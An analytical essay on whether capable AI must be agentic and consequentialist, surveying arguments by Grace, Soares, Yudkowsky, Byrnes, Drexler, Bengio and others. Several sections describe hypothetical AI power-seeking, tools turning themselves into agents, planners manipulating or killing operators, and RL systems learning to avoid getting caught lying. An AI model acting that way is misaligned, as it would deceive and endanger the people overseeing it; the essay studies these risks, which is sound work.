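# Whether intelligent entities are inevitably agents, and whether agents are inevitably consequentialists

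## The two questions and the terms they depend on

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence have long argued over two claims about what a very capable mind must be like. The agency claim is that anything intelligent enough has to be an agent, a system that acts on the world to bring things about and does more than answer questions. The consequentialism claim is that any capable agent has to choose its actions by the results it expects from them. People often hold both, partly because both fit the familiar picture of a superhuman machine that plans its way past every obstacle to its goal. But a person can accept either claim and reject the other. Someone who thinks we could build a superhuman question-answerer with no goals of its own may still expect every effective agent to be consequentialist. Others may think that intelligence always brings agency, yet see no reason why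 an agent could not live by rules, as many people try to.

The answers matter because the classic argument that advanced AI would be catastrophic uses both claims. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) sets out that argument before criticising it. In the argument, superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, the outcomes they aim at will probably be about as bad by human standards as an empty universe, and systems with such goals will probably end up in control of the future. The agency claim supports the first step, since without it there could be very powerful systems that pursue nothing. The consequentialism claim helps explain how even a modest-sounding goal could be deadly, because a system that always takes whichever action best serves its goal has reason to gain power and resources first (instrumental convergence). Agents that are not consequentialists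 could pursue goals and still leave most of the available power alone. The argument does not need either claim to be true of every possible system, however. The version on the wiki of AI Impacts, Grace's research group, requires only that "some" superhuman systems have goals, so a proof that harmless designs exist would not defeat it if somebody also builds the other kind.

### Intelligence, agents and goals

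Intelligence here means the capacity to predict, infer and solve problems across many domains, whether or not the system acts on its own. A definition that required acting would settle the agency claim without evidence from any actual system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, similarly defines "general-purpose AI" simply as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper from an AI ethics research group, instead treats agency as a core part of how AI systems become more intelligent, on the ground that acting is one of the main ways of learning. That may well be right, but it concerns how a system becomes intelligent, and a system that learned by acting could afterward do nothing but answer questions.

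Kenneth Einar Himma's *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* uses "agent" in an older, philosophical sense, for intentional beings that perform acts. People and dogs qualify, but trees do not, because growing leaves is not an act. AI researchers often use a less demanding definition. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, by Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphael Segerie (2025), counts as agency any observable tendency to steer outcomes consistently towards a target despite obstacles, whatever happens inside the system. A chess program that pursues checkmate against every opponent meets this definition whether or not it wants to win. Here, "agent" similarly means a system that selects actions to steer its surroundings and adapts when obstacles arise. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour coherently promotes some outcome.

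An agent is consequentialist if it chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects from them. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, a page on a wiki about making advanced AI safe, describes the process. The system forecasts the outcome of each available action, prefers some outcomes to others, and takes the action it expects to lead to the outcome it prefers.

### Four systems that separate the claims

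Acting on one's own and choosing by expected results are different properties, and ordinary examples fill all four combinations.

| | Chooses by comparing expected results | Does not choose that way |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts on its own** | A chess engine that searches for wins | A person who keeps promises at a cost |
| **Does not act on its own** | A route planner that only advises | A predictor of text |

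The chess engine looks ahead through its possible moves and the replies to them, then plays the move with the best expected result. Within the limited domain of chess, it is both an agent and a consequentialist.

The route planner also works by comparing results. It estimates the arrival time on each of many routes and displays the quickest. It never turns the wheel, however, and when a driver ignores the advice the planner recalculates from wherever the car now is and does nothing to get its way. (A planner wired to the steering would belong with the chess engine, which shows how little may separate an adviser from an agent.)

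A text predictor assigns a probability to each possible next word after "the capital of France is", without comparing possible futures or steering anything.

Suppose the person has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday and is then offered a well-paid shift. Her friend would forgive her for taking it. She turns the shift down, hires a van and finds another route when a road is closed, so she is plainly a resourceful agent. But she decided to go because she had promised, without comparing how the two Saturdays would turn out. An obvious reply is that she must value having kept her promise, and that this is an outcome like any other. If so, she is a consequentialist, and so is nearly everybody. One of the real disagreements is over what counts as an outcome.

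The examples in the table don't refute either claim, because both claims concern what happens as systems become more capable, and a route planner is not very capable. The examples do show that a system can have one of the two properties without the other, so an argument for one is not enough to establish the other.

### Expected utility

The standard mathematical model of choosing by consequences is expected utility. Each possible result of an action is assigned a utility, a number that is higher the more the agent prefers that result. The action's expected utility is the sum of these utilities, each multiplied by the probability of its result. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the action with the highest sum.

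Suppose a traveller can reach the airport by motorway or by a back road. On the motorway she has an 80% chance of arriving early and a 20% chance of missing her flight because of a traffic jam. The back road is certain to get her there just in time. She values arriving early at 10, arriving just in time at 9 and missing the flight at 0.

- Motorway: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8
- Back road: 1 × 9 = 9

She takes the back road, although only the motorway could give her the outcome she likes best. If the chance of a jam fell to 5%, the motorway would score 9.5 and she would switch. At 10%, the two routes would score the same. Her order of preference alone does not determine her choice. If she had given arriving just in time a 6, the order would be the same, but with the original chance of a jam the motorway would win by 8 to 6. This is why, as Arbital points out, a ranking is not enough for an agent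 that is unsure of its forecasts, and it needs a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes.

No physical system computes this sum for every action it could take. Grace notes that maximising utility exactly is computationally intractable, so people and machines can at best approximate it.

In this report, consequentialism is a way of making decisions, and it is compatible with any morals or none. In moral philosophy, the word refers to the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. A burglar who looks over three houses and picks the one with the best haul for the risk is deciding as a consequentialist in the report's sense. A philosopher who defends the moral view in print but keeps her promises out of habit isn't deciding that way, at least while the habit lasts. *Consequentialists*, an online essay on the AI-safety sense of the word, explicitly includes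 wholly amoral agents.

### Agency as a matter of degree

So far we have classified every system as either an agent or not, which is too crude. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo proposes breaking goal-directed agency into six abilities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser extent, in *AGI safety from first principles* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the breadth of human thought).

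| Component | What the system does | What a system low on it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | A physics model with a rich picture of the world that leaves out the model itself |
| Planning | Considers many possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones | A question-answerer limited to plans of the form "solve this part, then that part" |
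| Consequentialism | Judges plans by the value of their outcomes | A person who obeys rules whatever the result |
| Scale | Responds to effects that are far away or far in the future | An agent concerned only with small, nearby events |
| Coherence | Works as a unit towards the plan it judges best | A person whose impulses and considered aims conflict |
| Flexibility | Changes its plans as circumstances change | An insect that repeats a routine after the routine has stopped working |

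Ngo thinks a calculator probably has none of the six components, while a satellite navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent because it routes people around congestion. He credits most animals with some self-awareness, consequentialism and coherence, and the AGI of the traditional arguments with all six. He offers the list as a starting point and does not claim it is complete. The list is useful here because it treats consequentialism as one component among several. On his account, a system could plan far ahead, adapt well and be coherent while judging its plans partly by rules. The consequentialism claim rules out that combination for capable agents.

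Grace describes a similar range with a thermostat at one end. With a better algorithm, then control of the windows, then further improvements, it might eventually become a system that upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. She doubts that all cases fit on a single scale, because a system's tendency to make itself more consistent may be quite separate from how consistent it is now. *Agency is not a natural kind* goes further, arguing that "agency" is a handy summary of many facts about how a system decides and acts, and that it works well enough among humans but may mislead people when they apply it to AI. Asking about each component separately reduces that risk somewhat.

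### Training a language model

Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are hard to place among the four examples because their developers train them in stages that are quite different from one another.

In pretraining, the long first stage, the model processes an enormous amount of text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.3, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over the whole body of text. This produces a predictor, a system trained only to give accurate probabilities or continuations. To generate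 text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers often then train the model the same way on examples of the behaviour they want.

In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model produces a whole answer or carries out a whole task, a grader scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Four LLM loss functions, four flavors of LLM misalignment*, describes the graders in use: people who pick the answer they prefer, automatic checkers that test things like whether a program runs correctly, and other language models given written criteria.

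Reinforcement learning therefore selects for results, unlike prediction, but the trained model may not forecast results itself. Arbital gives the example of a program that learns the video game Pong by reinforcement. The program may have no notion of what will happen if it moves the paddle, because it only repeats what won before. Arbital calls such systems pseudoconsequentialist, and natural selection is another example. Their lack of foresight matters when conditions change. Natural selection shaped human desires in a world without birth control, and it could not foresee that people would one day satisfy those desires without having children.

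Researchers disagree about how much each stage of training contributes to a language model's abilities. *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's news account of the international report, reports that improvements increasingly come from work done after the initial training. Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, maintains that language models owe their abilities almost entirely to imitating human text, though he accepts that adding reinforcement learning makes them more capable. If he underestimates the contribution of reinforcement learning, present-day models are less like the text predictor, and more like game-playing programs, than he supposes.

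### What "inevitably" can mean

A claim that intelligent systems are inevitably agents, or that agents are inevitably consequentialists, may be true by definition or by theorem. *Consequentialists* uses "consequentialist", "agent" and "intelligence" as names for one thing, a physical structure that keeps accumulating resources. Both claims are true on that usage, but an engineer learns nothing from them, because a system could still predict the weather brilliantly without accumulating resources; it just wouldn't be called intelligent. Theorems are more informative. They are the starting point for coherence arguments, which aim to show that an agent will accept avoidable losses unless its choices fit the expected-utility model. But a theorem applies only to agents that satisfy its assumptions, so the dispute becomes whether real systems satisfy them.

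In a more practical sense, "inevitably" means that hard tasks require the property. Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), starts from an AI that could build and run innovative companies for years, or invent new scientific paradigms. Random actions would never achieve that, and he sees only two practical ways for the AI to find the right ones: consequentialism, meaning a search for actions that bring about desired futures, and imitation of skilled humans. Since he thinks imitation cannot carry a system far beyond human data, he concludes that superintelligence has to come from consequentialism. Even one system that did such work in some third way would refute him, but the work would have to be this hard, not the familiar work that chatbots do.

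In its weakest sense, "inevitably" means that training, selection or markets favour the property. Grey and Segerie expect economic pressure to turn tools into agents, because customers would rather give an aim such as "increase customer satisfaction" than an instruction such as "send this email". Other pressures can outweigh this one. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. Because the outcome depends on how strong these pressures are, AI Impacts treats whether the catastrophe argument succeeds as a quantitative question.

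Much of the dispute comes from switching between these meanings. Arbital's page uses all of them within a few paragraphs. It presents expected utility as the only coherent way of making certain choices, suggests that a machine might have to be consequentialist inside to be smart enough, and observes that natural selection, by optimising hard for reproduction, eventually produced humans who plan. Arbital offers these as grounds for worry and does not call the attempt to build non-consequentialist AI hopeless. But a hurried reader can easily conclude that the guess about training is as certain as the theorem about expected utility.

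People can equivocate on "goal-directed" in the same way. Grace doubts that the goal-directedness that markets reward or training produces is the kind that would make a system try to control everything. A company might pay for an assistant that pursues a sales target all week. That would not imply that the assistant's choices satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, much less that it would take over a power station to raise sales by one per cent.

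## The view that solving hard problems means choosing by consequences

The fullest case for both claims comes from Byrnes and from Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. All three researchers think that superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone. They start from the work such an AI would have to do, like running a company for years or founding a new science, and ask what kind of system could do it well.

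### Finishing long tasks

People had noticed that the AI of the time did badly at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that it didn't seem to want anything much. Soares (2023) argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* that these are more or less the same fact.

Suppose an AI has to get a bridge built, but the steel supplier goes bankrupt, the survey of the riverbed turns out to be wrong, and the council changes its rules. Nobody could have written instructions for all of this in advance. To finish, the AI has to notice each problem, find a way round it and return to building the bridge, rather than drift towards a new target at each setback. Soares calls this wanting in the behaviourist sense, meaning that a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whether or not it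 has feelings. A blender does not want to blend apples in this sense, but we might say it did if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and filled itself with apples.

This kind of wanting is nearly the same as agency in the sense used here, so if Soares is right, anything that can finish long tasks in a messy world is to that extent an agent. He treats wanting as a matter of degree and calls his claim almost tautological. Yudkowsky and Soares extend the claim to training in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect AI systems to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, because longer tasks require more initiative.

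Soares adds that the target need not be the one the trainers intended. His example, like Arbital's, is natural selection, which favoured leaving descendants but produced people who want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. He thinks an AI would similarly end up with a mix of aims that happened to correlate with success in training. So if his argument works, we can infer that a system which finishes long tasks is steering towards some target, but we can't infer which one.

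In the comments on Soares's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that a system can be good at answering "which action would get the most X?" without wanting X. One test is to ask it about Y instead. If it helps equally well with Y, it is skilled at working out what actions lead to, and the user supplies the goal. On Soares's definition, a chatbot already wants things if it suggests ways around obstacles when prompted and has some means of acting. But its users can change what it wants by typing something else. The usual arguments for catastrophe concern wants that people cannot control or test, and Christiano thinks Soares's argument is persuasive mostly because it shifts from one meaning of "wanting" to the other.

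Soares had argued elsewhere, in a passage that a commenter quoted against Christiano, that an adviser of this kind would not remain just an adviser for long. The world is too chaotic for anyone to write out a complete plan. A plan for a series of biology experiments would have to cover every possible result and say how to rethink the biology after each one. An adviser asked for a full plan would therefore give up, hand over a plan that includes running a reasoner in real time, or ask for new observations and supply one step at a time. In the last two cases, people would be relying on a live reasoner whose individual steps they may not understand.

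Another commenter saw nothing wrong with taking one step at a time. In a six-month project, a person could review each hour of the AI's actions and rate how promising they look. The AI might then aim only at actions the reviewer will like, not at the result six months away. The commenter admitted that this could be much less effective than training on final results. Still, the proposal exposes a gap in Soares's argument. Something has to keep bringing the work back to the bridge, but the engineer asking the questions could do that instead of the AI.

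### Success is not luck

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes uses probability to argue for the consequentialism claim. Suppose a new company's survival depends on fifty decisions, each with ten options, only one of which is right. Choosing at random would succeed once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. If an AI founds a successful company anyway, something must explain how it found the right actions, and Byrnes says only two explanations work in practice.

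Byrnes describes two ways to solve hard problems. One is consequentialism, which he finds in reinforcement learning agents and planning programs, and the other is imitation of skilled humans. To imitate, a system has to turn a prediction of what someone would do into an action of its own. This takes a language model almost no extra work, because the software outputs the predicted token. Byrnes says people can't learn this way. A person predicts a friend's words as sounds but has to send commands to the larynx to say them, and no simple mechanical step turns one into the other.

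Byrnes expects systems that imitate people to behave very differently from systems that search for whatever scores best. An imitator picks up people's habits, and most people are not ruthless. A search that is rewarded for making a human happy may find that forcibly drugging the human is the surest method, and one that is penalized for lying may learn only to avoid getting caught. Byrnes thinks people who built reinforcement learning agents in the 2010s would confirm that such programs, when they work at all, are ruthless by default.

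But someone could accept the rest of the argument without the claim about ruthlessness. Several commenters pointed out that people are consequentialist enough to have built a civilisation, yet most are not sociopaths. Byrnes agrees, and credits our evolved social instincts. He thinks that an equivalent for AI probably exists but that nobody has found it yet.

Byrnes thinks superintelligence would come from consequentialism whether or not it comes from language models. He expects language models to keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, in which case he thinks they will never get far beyond human data and some other kind of AI will overtake them. If somebody does find a way to take them far beyond human data, he thinks it will be by giving them the full power of consequentialism. His evidence that consequentialism can go far beyond existing data is that humans invented writing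 and chemistry with brains of the same design as in the Pleistocene and no training data on either subject.

### The sealed box

Byrnes uses a thought experiment to explain what he means by going far beyond the data. He imagines millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He thinks language models as we know them could not produce anything like the science and technology that people have produced since 30,000 BC. He works through what that would take in his replies to commenters on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*.

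1. The models have to keep their discoveries somewhere. Byrnes doubts that the context window (the text a model can consult while it works) would do, because language models cope badly with a mass of interlinked ideas unlike anything in their training data. So the discoveries have to go into the weights, the model's internal numbers.
2. Something has to decide which ideas go in. If the models keep whatever seems right to them, some mistakes will get in, later work will build on the mistakes, and after enough rounds the box will fill with nonsense.
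3. The box therefore needs a ground truth, some test that separates good ideas from bad ones. Byrnes argues that such a test basically amounts to an objective function, a score that training pushes upwards.
4. The learning that comes from this objective keeps growing, while the human text the models started with does not. Eventually nearly everything in the weights comes from the objective, and whatever niceness the models took from people has been diluted away.

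The third step seems to me the weakest if "objective" means a goal in the world. A model in the box could learn to predict the tides well by correcting its forecasts against the actual tides. It would have a ground truth and a score to improve, but nothing would reward it for changing the tides.

Yudkowsky partly answered this in September 2021, in an online debate with Ngo about the difficulty of making AI safe. He pointed out that science usually involves devising experiments, which means searching for set-ups whose consequences would distinguish one hypothesis from another. He conceded that an AI which only analysed observations it had played no part in producing might be less dangerous than an active scientist. A civilisation in a box would surely need active scientists, so it would have to choose some of its actions by their expected results. But seeking informative experiments is very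 different from the ruthless maximisation in step 4.

A commenter who was more hopeful about language models disputed step 4. The commenter argued that developers could keep training the models' character throughout, so that it never becomes a negligible share of what they learn, and that people interpret new experiences in light of their existing values, which often strengthens those values. The commenter thought it more likely than not that a good character would survive, but was less confident about superintelligence. Byrnes complains that optimists say somebody will solve continual learning without explaining where the training data would come from. Continued character training at least partly answers this, but nobody has tested it over anything like the centuries in the box.

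### Plans strong enough to work

Ngo suggested an AI that writes plans for humans to look at but carries out none of them, which might let people get the benefits of a superhuman planner while doing all the acting themselves. Yudkowsky replied that this would make little difference, because "it's not the way you're doing the work that's dangerous, it's the work". If a superintelligence designs a nanomachine, he argued, it hardly matters whether it sends the DNA sequence to the laboratory itself or a person retypes it into an email.

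Yudkowsky argues in his debate with Ngo that any plan that achieves something difficult is a path through a complicated world to a particular result, and that whatever found the path must in effect have searched for it. To leave psychology out of the argument, he imagines a broken time machine that has no mind and emits whatever outputs will lead to more paper clips. If killing its builders would lead to more paper clips, some of its outputs will kill them. By contrast, a program that prints "go save the world" is safe, because finding that plan took no work and following it achieves nothing.

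He also doubted that a rulebook could replace the search, because in a complicated world even a simple goal calls for complicated behaviour. A person who wants dinner will hunt, shop or knock on a neighbour's door, depending on the circumstances. Rules that got the same result would need an entry for every circumstance, making the book too big to exist. Ngo agreed that rules can't simply replace consequentialism, but he saw no reason why a high-level goal like obedience should be less natural for a mind than a goal like making paper clips.

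Ngo then proposed a planner that solves only hypothetical problems. He said it would reason about consequences without being a consequentialist, because it would not choose its answers to get anything. Yudkowsky accepted that such a system was possible and might be somewhat safer, but said anybody could make it dangerous by giving it the real world as its next hypothetical. Ngo also wondered whether training could produce a planner that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system that designs nanomachines and spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal.

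I think Yudkowsky is right that having a human carry out a plan adds little protection when the human cannot understand it. But this point is about danger and does not show that a planner has to be an agent. The hypothetical planner is a far more powerful version of the route planner from the previous section, which compares results but does not drive. If Yudkowsky is right, we might be in almost as much danger even if the agency claim is false.

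Yudkowsky also accepts that some possible designs are not dangerous. He told Ngo that very little is necessary across every possible design, and he kept correcting Ngo's summaries to add "by default". He compares the problem to building an AI that drives red cars well but cannot drive blue ones. This is possible in principle, but the first good driver of red cars that training finds will almost certainly drive blue ones too. Rohin Shah, who edits a newsletter on AI alignment, reads him the same way. Shah (2022) summarizes him as saying that world-changing plans are consequentialist because the simplest way to get them makes them so. Yudkowsky also appeals to coherence arguments, which concern agents that lose out by trading in circles, but the argument about plans does not need them.

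### Whether there are only two explanations

One commenter asked Byrnes for his argument that consequentialism and imitation are the only options. He replied that conventional programming can also do impressive things, though he doesn't expect it to produce superintelligence. He thinks that if another approach plausibly could, plenty of people would be working on it and he would have heard of it.

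That is reasonable evidence about what researchers know how to do now, but it isn't proof and could go out of date quickly. A researcher drawing up the same list in 2005 might well have left out imitating human text on an enormous scale.

Commenters on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* suggested other candidates. One was bootstrapping, in which a model that imitates intelligent people thinks about a problem for a very long time and developers then train it on the best of what it wrote. Byrnes objects that unless the thinking is perfect, training will make the model more confident in its mistakes, and the next round will build on them. He assumes that people are already trying this and says we'll find out how far it gets. Another candidate was scaffolding, conventional software that calls on language models for parts of a job. Byrnes again objects that the context window would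 have to hold whole new fields that are missing from the weights.

Both replies are predictions about engineering. The bootstrapping reply also depends on developers having no good way to catch mistakes. Where a computer can check the answers, developers can discard the failures and train on the rest. Byrnes could say that the checker is then a ground truth and so an objective. But if every reliable check counts as consequentialism, his two explanations cover nearly everything, and we can infer much less from them about how the system would behave.

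A third suggestion, that people learn a great deal from random observations that surprise them, fits his categories badly. Such learning isn't imitation, and the commenter who raised it couldn't see why it would be consequentialist enough to be very risky.

### Imitating people who invent

A commenter argued at length with Byrnes that a perfect imitator of people should invent things, since people do. On this view, an imitator of Stone Age humans that never invented writing would be a bad imitator, and its failure would be evidence about the quality of present-day language models but not about the limits of imitation.

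Byrnes answered with a narrower claim. He said that language models are good at imitating Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics), but not at imitating the change from one to the other. A model shown the diaries of a thousand people learning category theory will learn category theory, along with the usual beginners' misconceptions, but it won't learn how to make sense of a subject that nobody has invented yet. He says that language models clearly capture deep knowledge when they answer a question, but he thinks they lack people's ability to go on learning for years.

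The commenter then asked whether competent adults who could remember only the past hour, but took obsessive notes, could eventually invent almost anything. Byrnes replied that they obviously could not. He imagined such people trying to invent linear algebra, each working for an hour and leaving notes for the next. A newcomer needs much more than an hour to get comfortable with concepts like matrices and eigenvectors, so after a while every shift would end before the worker had caught up. It's a good example, but the conclusion depends on how much a worker can absorb in one shift, and engineers can try to increase that amount in a language model.

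In a March 2026 follow-up post, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes considers a hypothetical language model that keeps learning by updating its weights. He argues that this learning would come from the code that gathers data and adjusts the weights in a loop, not from imitation.

This seems right, but it is partly a matter of labelling. Refusing to call the loop imitation does not make it consequentialist, since it might only be training the model to predict better. Byrnes still needs the ground-truth argument from the sealed box to show that the loop leads to consequentialism.

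We can test more directly whether models can invent by withholding ideas from their training data. Soares suggested training a model only on data from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines ought to do. He did not expect the next generation of models to come up with the indirect answers that researchers later proposed, which avoid writing down human values. A commenter on Soares's essay generalised this to removing every trace of some deep insight from the training data and seeing whether the model can find it unaided. If it did, the success would be hard to attribute to copying, whatever we called the training method.

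### New mathematics and reinforcement learning

Byrnes's view of present-day models rests on his claim that their abilities come almost entirely from pretraining. He supports this claim with 2025 papers by Karan and Du, Venhoff and colleagues, and Yue and colleagues, who play down the contribution of reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. A commenter objected that developers now use much more reinforcement learning, so these papers may not stay relevant for long.

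Another commenter asked whether Byrnes would change his mind if reinforcement learning came to dominate training and the models still weren't psychopathic. It depends what "dominate" means, he replied. Reinforcement learning could use most of the computing power while pretraining still supplied most of the ability. He would want to see the influence of pretraining diluted to irrelevance, and he named some results that would confuse him if the model still behaved decently:

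- A company skips pretraining and uses only reinforcement learning from a random start. He would definitely be confused.
- A company uses so much reinforcement learning that the model's written reasoning is no longer in any recognisable language. He would probably be confused.
- Models produce results that the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) had essentially no chance of producing, say 10⁻¹⁰⁰, however cleverly anyone sampled from it. He might be confused.

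He added that being confused is weaker than changing his mind, since he might find some way to make sense of the result.

The last of these is the most useful for judging ordinary language models. If a base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and reinforcement learning raises that to one in two, the training has made an existing ability reliable. If the base model's chance is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, it would almost certainly fail even with a billion attempts a second since the Big Bang, which is fewer than 10²⁷ attempts. Reinforcement learning would then have to find something that imitation did not supply.

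A new theorem from a language model would not settle the matter by itself, because the proof would not show which stage of training made it possible. Finding that out would require measuring how often the base model could have found the proof.

Mathematics is also unusually well suited to an AI that isn't much of an agent. Yudkowsky told Ngo that human mathematics is full of goals, since people prove smaller results on the way to larger ones, and that a machine would need something to direct its search. He still thought it plausible that people could build a superhuman, non-agentic prover of formal theorems. He expected more trouble with science, where the AI has to model the real world. So a machine that proves new theorems may well choose its steps by where they lead, without trying to bring about anything outside the proof.

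If reinforcement learning produced a model's new theorems, Byrnes would be wrong about where that model's abilities came from, but his larger view would gain support, because a search for what works would have taken a system beyond human data. The model's conduct would then be evidence on whether such a search makes a system ruthless. If pretraining produced them, imitation could take a model further than many people assume. Byrnes already accepts that language models can sometimes go a small step beyond what people have done, so an occasional new theorem would not be much evidence against his view. It would be stronger evidence if models built a new field on top of another new field with no human help.

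## The view that intelligence does not need agency

People who deny that intelligence requires agency start from the ordinary idea that working out an answer and acting on it are separate steps, and that software can stop once it has the answer. Byrnes, Soares and Yudkowsky start instead from the hardest jobs an AI might do. Most of those who deny the requirement still expect somebody to build agents. Since 2012, they have described with increasing precision what a very intelligent non-agent might be like.

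### Tools that display their answers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the idea its best-known early form in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of the organisation that later became MIRI. He compared two kinds of system, both of which calculate which action would maximise some quantity the user cares about. An agent then takes that action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely effects and some good alternatives, and lets the user decide what to do. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which finds a route but doesn't drive the car. He thought most software already worked this way and that very powerful AI could too.

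Yudkowsky replied that year with the argument he later put to Ngo, that finding a good plan already takes a powerful search. A route planner also has to search, but displaying a plan for a person to check gives less protection as problems get harder. A driver can check a route at a glance because only a few things about it matter. A plan to cure a disease might have thousands of side effects, and the software would have to select which ones to show.

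Suppose a hospital asks a tool for the best plan to shorten its waiting lists within its budget. A good plan would make the best use of the hospital's resources, including the tool itself. If the tool could schedule operations far better than the staff do, the best plan may be to put it in charge of scheduling. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who works on AI safety, argues more generally in *Tools want to become agents* that for almost any goal, the best plan a clever enough tool could find is to turn itself into an agent with that goal. He adds that this plan gets better as the tool gets cleverer. The plan might make the tool an agent only as a side effect of something complicated, or by getting people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

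A commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would stop. Somebody replied that it could first suggest a plan that turns it into an agent, and then stop. The reply seems right. But "want" in Armstrong's title is stronger than his argument needs. The hospital's tool can recommend itself without wanting to be in charge, as long as it ranks plans and knows that a plan could use it. A weather forecasting system does neither. The hospital still has to agree to the plan, so the argument matters most when the plan is too complicated for anyone to see how it would change the tool's role.

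### Superintelligence as a set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that researchers had imagined superintelligence as one mind with goals, whereas the AI industry mostly produces systems for particular jobs, such as translating a document or designing a component. Each system takes a request, uses a limited amount of time and computing power on it, and delivers a result. Drexler argued that as these systems cover more jobs, including those that make up AI research, they could together do anything a superintelligent agent could do. AI would still speed up the development of AI, but through many systems that each do part of the research rather than through one system that rewrites itself.

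In Soares's bridge example, one service could survey the riverbed, another could compare steel suppliers, and a third could check the design against the council's rules. The engineer would direct the work, and none of the services would need to have the goal of getting the bridge built.

Drexler's picture fits less well where nobody knows in advance how to divide up the work. Anyone founding a new science has to discover what the sub-problems are, which may be most of the difficulty. People could ask a planning service to do the dividing, but then that service would do much of the thinking that worries Yudkowsky. Drexler accepts that people could also build agents, and treats them as one product among many. (The essayist Gwern Branwen argues that they would outcompete the tools.)

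### Language models that portray agents

Large language models do not look much like Drexler's narrow services, because the same model can translate a contract, debug a program and play a scheming villain. *Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer janus, proposes that a model trained to predict text has learned to simulate the things that produce text, including people. The laws of physics apply equally to both armies in a battle, and a language model can similarly write the orders of both generals in a war story. The generals are agents, at least within the story, but the model has no stake in who wins.

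The simulators reading explains how a purely pretrained model can show great skill while its apparent goals change with every prompt, which is puzzling under the agency claim. The reading is less reassuring about what the model might do. If a model writes the emails of a ruthless businessman and another program sends them, the recipients are dealing with something that behaves like a ruthless businessman. Developers also train most models further to play one character well, and they reward that character for results. The simulators reading therefore describes a pretrained predictor better than it describes a finished assistant.

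The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman also treat intelligence as separable from agency. They describe intelligence as a capacity that developers can build up in a model and that other people or programs can direct. Barak has compared a pretrained model to a forklift, which supplies the strength while somebody else drives. He estimated that 99.9% of the computing goes into training the predictor, and that the rest of the training adds a thin layer that makes it a useful chatbot or agent. He expected most of the computing to keep going into prediction, because a system cannot make trillions of small adjustments if it has to act in the world and wait for the result each time.

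But the wait can be very short. A computer can check in seconds whether a program passes its tests, which is one reason developers have been able to put more effort into reinforcement learning since Barak wrote. The share of computing is also a poor guide to how a system will behave, just as a forklift driver decides where the load goes while supplying almost none of the energy that lifts it.

### An AI that only explains

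Karnofsky and Drexler rely largely on how people use AI systems, and the simulators reading relies on a side effect of how developers train them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, instead wants to design AI systems without agency from the start. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that only explains what it observes and answers questions.

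"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" (Bengio et al., 2025) describes agency as having three parts, each of which comes in degrees: intelligence, affordances (the ability to affect the world) and goal-directedness. It argues that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most disasters of this kind. The proposed Scientist AI is intelligent but has hardly any affordances, because it can only output probabilities. Its designers also try to remove goal-directedness altogether.

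Their test for goal-directedness is whether a system prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A program that sorts X-rays and gets the same penalty for every mistake has no such preference. If its developers double the penalty for missed tumours, it does have one, though it still does nothing to bring any outcome about. Having a preference takes much less than steering past obstacles, so a system without one should fall well short of agency in the sense used here.

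The Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Each theory gets a weight that depends on how well it fits the data and how short it is. In the standard version, every extra bit of description halves the weight, so a theory ten bits longer than a rival that fits equally well gets about a thousandth of the weight. The system then averages over the theories. If two equally weighted theories remain, and a drug has no chance of causing harm under one and a 40% chance under the other, the answer is 20%. Statisticians call the probabilities this weighting produces the Bayesian posterior.

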